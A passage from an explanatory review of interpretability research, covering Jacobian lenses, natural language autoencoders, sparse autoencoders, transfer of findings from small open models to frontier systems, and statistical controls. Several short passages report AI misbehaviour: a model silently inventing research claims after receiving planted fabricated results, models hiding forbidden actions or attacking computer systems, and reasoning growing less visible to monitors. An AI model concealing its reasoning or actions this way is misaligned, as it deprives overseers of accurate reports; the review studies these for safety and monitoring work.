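The most awkward result came from the two-hop questions, where swapping the intermediate concept had some effect in Qwen, but swapping in the new answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and their concepts too closely related, like France and Paris. In that case, the model could combine a general sense of "French" with "capital city" instead of first identifying the country. The difference in timing makes this unlikely for Sonnet, but it remains possible for Qwen.

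Nanda still considers the evidence for some kind of working memory in language models very strong. His group did not repeat the experiments on the fourteen tasks, so the evidence for the summarisation result comes only from Gurnee and colleagues. Compute should not be much of an obstacle to repeating them, since Nanda's group built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

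### Reading a judgement about a document

The lens may also help explain why a model departs from its sources. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and described research progress that it had made up. The lens listed "fake", "injection", "false" and "fraud" at a position inside the fabricated results.

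A reader of the response would have seen only hallucinated claims, with no sign that the model had recognised the documents as false. Similarly, when a model corrects a false claim in a summary without saying so, a reader might not see that the model recognised the claim as false. These concepts plausibly influenced the response in this case, but the researchers did not test this by changing them.

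A list of words also leaves out how the words are related, so it would not reveal a summary that reverses who sued whom.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces sentences instead. It uses two more copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, on the assumption that the second copy can only succeed if the description is informative. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions showed that it planned to end a line with "rabbit".

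The descriptions can be wrong. One attributed phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. A description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate, because the two copies learn together and the second can learn to extract useful information from a false sentence. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, whereas the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding.

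Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by giving an AI investigator the output of one or the other and asking it to assess 18 claims about Claude Opus 4.6, drawn from six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the other method on four transcripts. On the remaining two, the J-lens scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the other method scored 10.0 and 9.9.

In one of those two cases, Claude answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens found nothing specifically Russian that early. Either the J-lens failed to detect a real representation or the autoencoder's output was wrong. The benchmark can't be used to determine which, because its correct answers came from the autoencoder study.

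## Why small-model results are hard to carry over to frontier systems

Most of the detailed experiments on recall and summarisation used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. How well their results carry over to frontier systems, the most capable deployed models, depends on whether the result is a research method, the location of a component, a mechanism, or a trained detector. So far, methods have transferred best and exact locations worst.

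### Methods and locations

A method transfers if it gives useful results on a new model, even if they differ from the results on the old one. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens on Claude, and it largely transferred when other researchers applied it to Gemma and Qwen. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. The original lens weights every token position equally in its averages, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, averages each cluster separately, and combines the averages using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It finds unstated intermediate concepts more reliably than the original and still needs only one matrix per layer.

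Here the method went from a frontier model to open ones. Transfers in the opposite direction have been less successful. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models. Teams that mapped the features of the same model also got different results.

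Exact locations barely transfer between models. Changing two heads in GPT-2 small made it give many more true answers despite a false statement in the prompt, but the closest equivalent change in Llama 3.1 8B had little effect. Even two training runs of the same small summariser produced different specialised heads. Rough positions can transfer, since the early to middle layers process the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, Llama and Qwen. But a frontier model may have a different number of layers, so a finding at layer 15 of 48 can at best indicate a position about a third of the way up.

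### Mechanisms and detectors

The best argument for optimism is that different models can learn similar mechanisms. Researchers found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in both Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they influence whether the model declines to answer. Two companies trained the models separately, and the researchers used different tools (SAEs for Gemma and a cross-layer transcoder for Haiku), so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If training tends to produce the same mechanism in different models, researchers can work it out in a small open model and then look for it in a large closed one.

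The match is only partial. Activating the features for known names made Haiku answer questions about people it did not know, whereas the equivalent change in Gemma 2 2B hardly reduced refusals. Haiku is also Anthropic's small model, so the comparison does not cover the largest systems. Other mechanisms have transferred less well. Concept swaps gave good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses an unstated concept such as "spider" to find an answer, but similar swaps in Qwen 3.6 27B were inconclusive. A mechanism found in one model is therefore a good hypothesis about another, but it must be tested in that model too.

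A trained detector is harder to move because its weights refer to particular neurons or heads, which have no exact counterparts in another model. Moving the attention-based detector for summaries from Llama 2 7B to 13B required an extra regression between the two models' heads, and the detector lost accuracy. Even within the same model, classifiers built on H-neurons often failed on a different kind of question. A detector doesn't have to be moved if its own model processes the other model's text. An open model could then check a frontier system's answers without access to that system's weights.

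### Outsiders do not have the weights

Patching, ablation and steering all require access to a model's activations while it runs, and most companies with the strongest models keep the weights private. Outsiders can ask Claude or GPT questions but cannot repeat experiments such as removing verbalisable concepts from Sonnet 4.5. Some open models have trillions of weights, so size is no longer the main barrier.

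OpenAI began to give some outsiders more access in November 2026. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four independent assessors and will share some internal resources with them, including model checkpoints and training data. This falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Researchers from one assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This work may not produce any evidence about factual recall or summarisation. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind those conclusions.

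Outsiders may not know how a closed model is built. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether Goodfire's methods for studying neurons apply to the laboratories' non-public architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

### The cost and coverage of feature dictionaries

Even researchers inside a laboratory, who have the weights, must pay for the analysis and interpret the results. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and its creators got satisfying attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A larger model would presumably need a larger dictionary of features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than 20 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind,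 Apollo Research and elsewhere, lists both the cost of such dictionaries and the errors they leave as unsolved problems.

Summaries take more work to explain because each attribution graph covers only one token. A 60-token summary needs 60 graphs, and if a quarter of them were satisfying, 45 tokens would still lack a good explanation. A researcher could skip words like "the", but would have to decide in advance which tokens reveal why the model chose one fact over another. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they would not explain why the model attended to one paragraph of the article instead of another.

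Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the same problem with SAEs, where even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They partly solve this by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and training an SAE on the averages. If 100 features are typically active at a time (an invented figure), a 60-token summary gives 6,000 activations with an ordinary SAE and 100 with this one.

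The turn-averaged sparse autoencoder (SAE) was tested on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

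The averages lose detail, though. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Turn averages might therefore help explain what a summary is about or why it is poor overall, but they are less suited to finding a single wrong name in it.

### Bigger models use more neurons per token

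Dictionaries would matter less if the neurons of frontier models were readable. Cammarata reports that models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, give results similar to those for Qwen3 32B, and argues that size helps because bigger models learn narrower neurons. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses, once decoded, contained "pr" words. Hindustan Times says it is too early to tell whether the approach will scale to the millions of neurons in frontier models.

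More readable neurons do not make an explanation shorter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the most strongly activated neurons on each token. It measured how many neurons each model needs to keep the rise in its prediction error to 2.9% or less, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had found in their Qwen model. The table shows the results for models without expert layers.

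| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because larger models have many more neurons. Some of that rise may come from the test. Larger models start with a lower prediction error, so a 2.9% increase allows them less additional error in absolute terms.

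Larger models may respond differently to the same intervention partly because it removes a smaller share of the neurons they need. Switching off 100 neurons removes 0.7% of those the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for a token, but 0.03% of those the largest needs. If other neurons can supply the same fact, as the redundant paths in Llama 3.1 8B suggest, the larger model's answer may not change at all. A null result would therefore not show that the mechanism is absent. Researchers would have to switch off more neurons, which makes side effects more likely.

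### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so two tokens can pass through different weights in the same layer. This complicates patching, because replacing one name with another may also change which experts process it. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the different input to the experts, the different choice of experts, or both.

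Expert neurons also look unusually selective, and so easier to interpret, when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from measuring neurons on tokens that are already alike. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model in the Goodfire study, where routing depends less on what the token is.

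The Goodfire team removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations but left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% without it. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

### Causes outside a single forward pass

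The patching experiments follow one forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Frontier systems often write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can search the web. Suppose a system first writes "Merkel grew up in Germany, so her mother tongue is German" and then answers "German". It can copy the answer from the reasoning it has already written. Patching at that point would identify the heads that copy the word, but not how the model recalled the fact, because the recall happened in an earlier forward pass.

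When a system searches the web, the decisive cause of its answer may be the page that the search engine ranked first. A researcher could test this by replacing the page, or a sentence of the model's reasoning, and rerunning the whole system. They would have to repeat the test many times because the system may search for something else on the next run. Tools such as activation patching would still be useful at particular steps, such as the one that determines whether the model relies on the page.

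The written reasoning is easy to read but leaves things out, as when GPT-4o changed a claim in a summary without mentioning the change in its reasoning. The problem may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An explanation of a frontier system's answer therefore has to cover the system's unwritten computation as well as its written reasoning.

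### Which facts small and large models lack

Small and large models also fail on different facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier against databases. The researchers multiplied the resulting accuracy score by a relevance score to get recall quality, which ranges from 0 to 1.

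In the main analysis they used 16 models without expert layers, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights (the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the probes. The curve predicts the following scores:

| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
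|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Having ten times as many weights adds 1.48 inside the brackets for a model, and having ten times as many works adds 0.46 for a topic. The larger model can therefore recall a topic about 1,600 times rarer as well as the smaller model recalls the more common one. Small models should recall only the best-known facts, while large models should recall those and fail mainly on obscure ones.

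The references fit this prediction. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. The smallest models recalled hardly anything. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, but a web search seems more practical than a model of either size.

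The fit has an R² of 0.599, so size and topic frequency together account for about 60% of the variation in scores. Size alone accounts for 42%. Differences in training presumably explain much of the rest, because models of the same size could differ in score by as much as 0.23. The extension to all 38 models is less precise because the developers of closed models do not disclose their sizes. In 37 of the 38, recall was better on more common topics. For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted recall even though each token uses only part of the network.

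Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with superposition. If a model stores facts along nearly random directions in a space of N dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, or 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. A fact that appeared often in training leaves a signal strong enough to stand out despite heavy interference, whereas a rare fact needs a larger model, where interference is weaker. The data fit this account but do not establish it. If Cammarata is right that superposition is mostly the wrong explanation, the curve could still hold for another reason. The study is also correlational, covers only English-language references, and uses the number of scholarly works on a topic to estimate how often it appears in training data.

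If the pattern holds for other facts, the same prompt tests a small model and a frontier model differently. A frontier model may reliably recall a fact that an 8-billion-weight model only just recalls, and its recall may be more redundant. A fairer comparison would match facts by how reliably each model recalls them. The pattern also limits the workaround of having an open model read a frontier system's answers. If the open model's probe relies on that model's own knowledge, it will have the least information about the obscure facts that the frontier system is most likely to get wrong.

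### Plausible explanations of random networks

A result can carry over to a frontier system only if it is real in the small model, and running many tests without correcting for their number can produce false results. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under standard analyses without this correction, parts of its brain seemed to respond. With 600 independent tests at the usual 5% level, about 30 would come out positive by chance if there were no real effects.

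*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that language models have the same problem. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were random, so the network had learned nothing. Several components of the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple tests. The probe could succeed without the network computing sentiment, because even a random network gives "great" and "awful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which.

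Like probes, SAEs can be misleading, since they have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Some methods for finding circuits or matching a network to an algorithm have also produced explanations of random networks. Experiments that change a model's answer about Merkel's language from "German" to "English" are less exposed to this problem, because a random network does not store that fact. But researchers can still mislabel the components they change.

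The basic control is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with randomised weights. Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on the trained model, while its accuracy on 20 random copies averages 70% and never exceeds 74%. Accuracy is higher on the trained model than on all 20 copies, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Training seems to have added about 15 percentage points, rather than the 35 suggested by a comparison with guessing, which would be 50% accurate.

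*The Dead Salmons* also recommends more specific controls. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers to see whether the result depends on what that block learned, or shuffle the labels to see whether the probe is merely memorising. They can also randomly rotate the residual stream, which preserves the information but mixes the coordinates, or repeat the analysis on a partly trained version of the model. Several of these controls need at most one forward pass, so they are practical even for large models. However, outsiders cannot use the controls that require changing a closed model's weights.

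Random controls do not help when several explanations are correct. If a model can produce a fact by either of two routes, two teams can each find a real circuit and disagree about how the model works. *The Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a deeper problem than chance findings. It recommends using more varied interventions to tell the routes apart and, where that fails, reporting every explanation that fits. The redundant paths in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that this will often be necessary for facts. These standards apply to testing claims, and the paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

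### SAEs against simpler methods

SAEs have a mixed record against simpler alternatives. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use feature maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. *The Dead Salmons* cites work from 2025 in which SAEs often failed to generalise. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from plain neurons, which need no extra training, are about as small as those built from SAE features. SAEs with partly frozen random values have also scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

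Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned, but the usual average scores cannot distinguish these from artefacts. Applying the random-network control to individual features would be more informative, because a feature that appears just as clearly in a random copy provides little information about the trained model.

SAEs make most sense when researchers do not know what to look for. Der and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic look for features active in worrying transcripts, such as one for recognising an evaluation, and then use them to monitor other transcripts. Researchers found the unknown-name features in Gemma 2 through a similar search, but they already had lists of known and unknown names and could have trained a probe instead. Labelled data exist for detecting unsupported claims in summaries, so a simple probe is the natural first choice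 for that task, and an SAE would need to outperform it to be worth the extra work.

### Laboratories' positions in late 2026

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The team had replaced ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal with work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and it wanted to measure progress with empirical feedback.

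Anthropic's team followed a similar course. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models, which makes it more urgent to build monitors that read activations. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

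For facts and summaries, the change probably favours detectors over complete circuits. A monitor that warns of a false claim can be useful even if nobody knows how the model came to write it. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a practical benchmark can also give misleading results if researchers do not compare the method with a random network or report their uncertainty.

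Goodfire is pursuing the older goal of understanding a whole network. Cammarata argues that this may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". inneratom-ai plans to label neurons independently to test the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.
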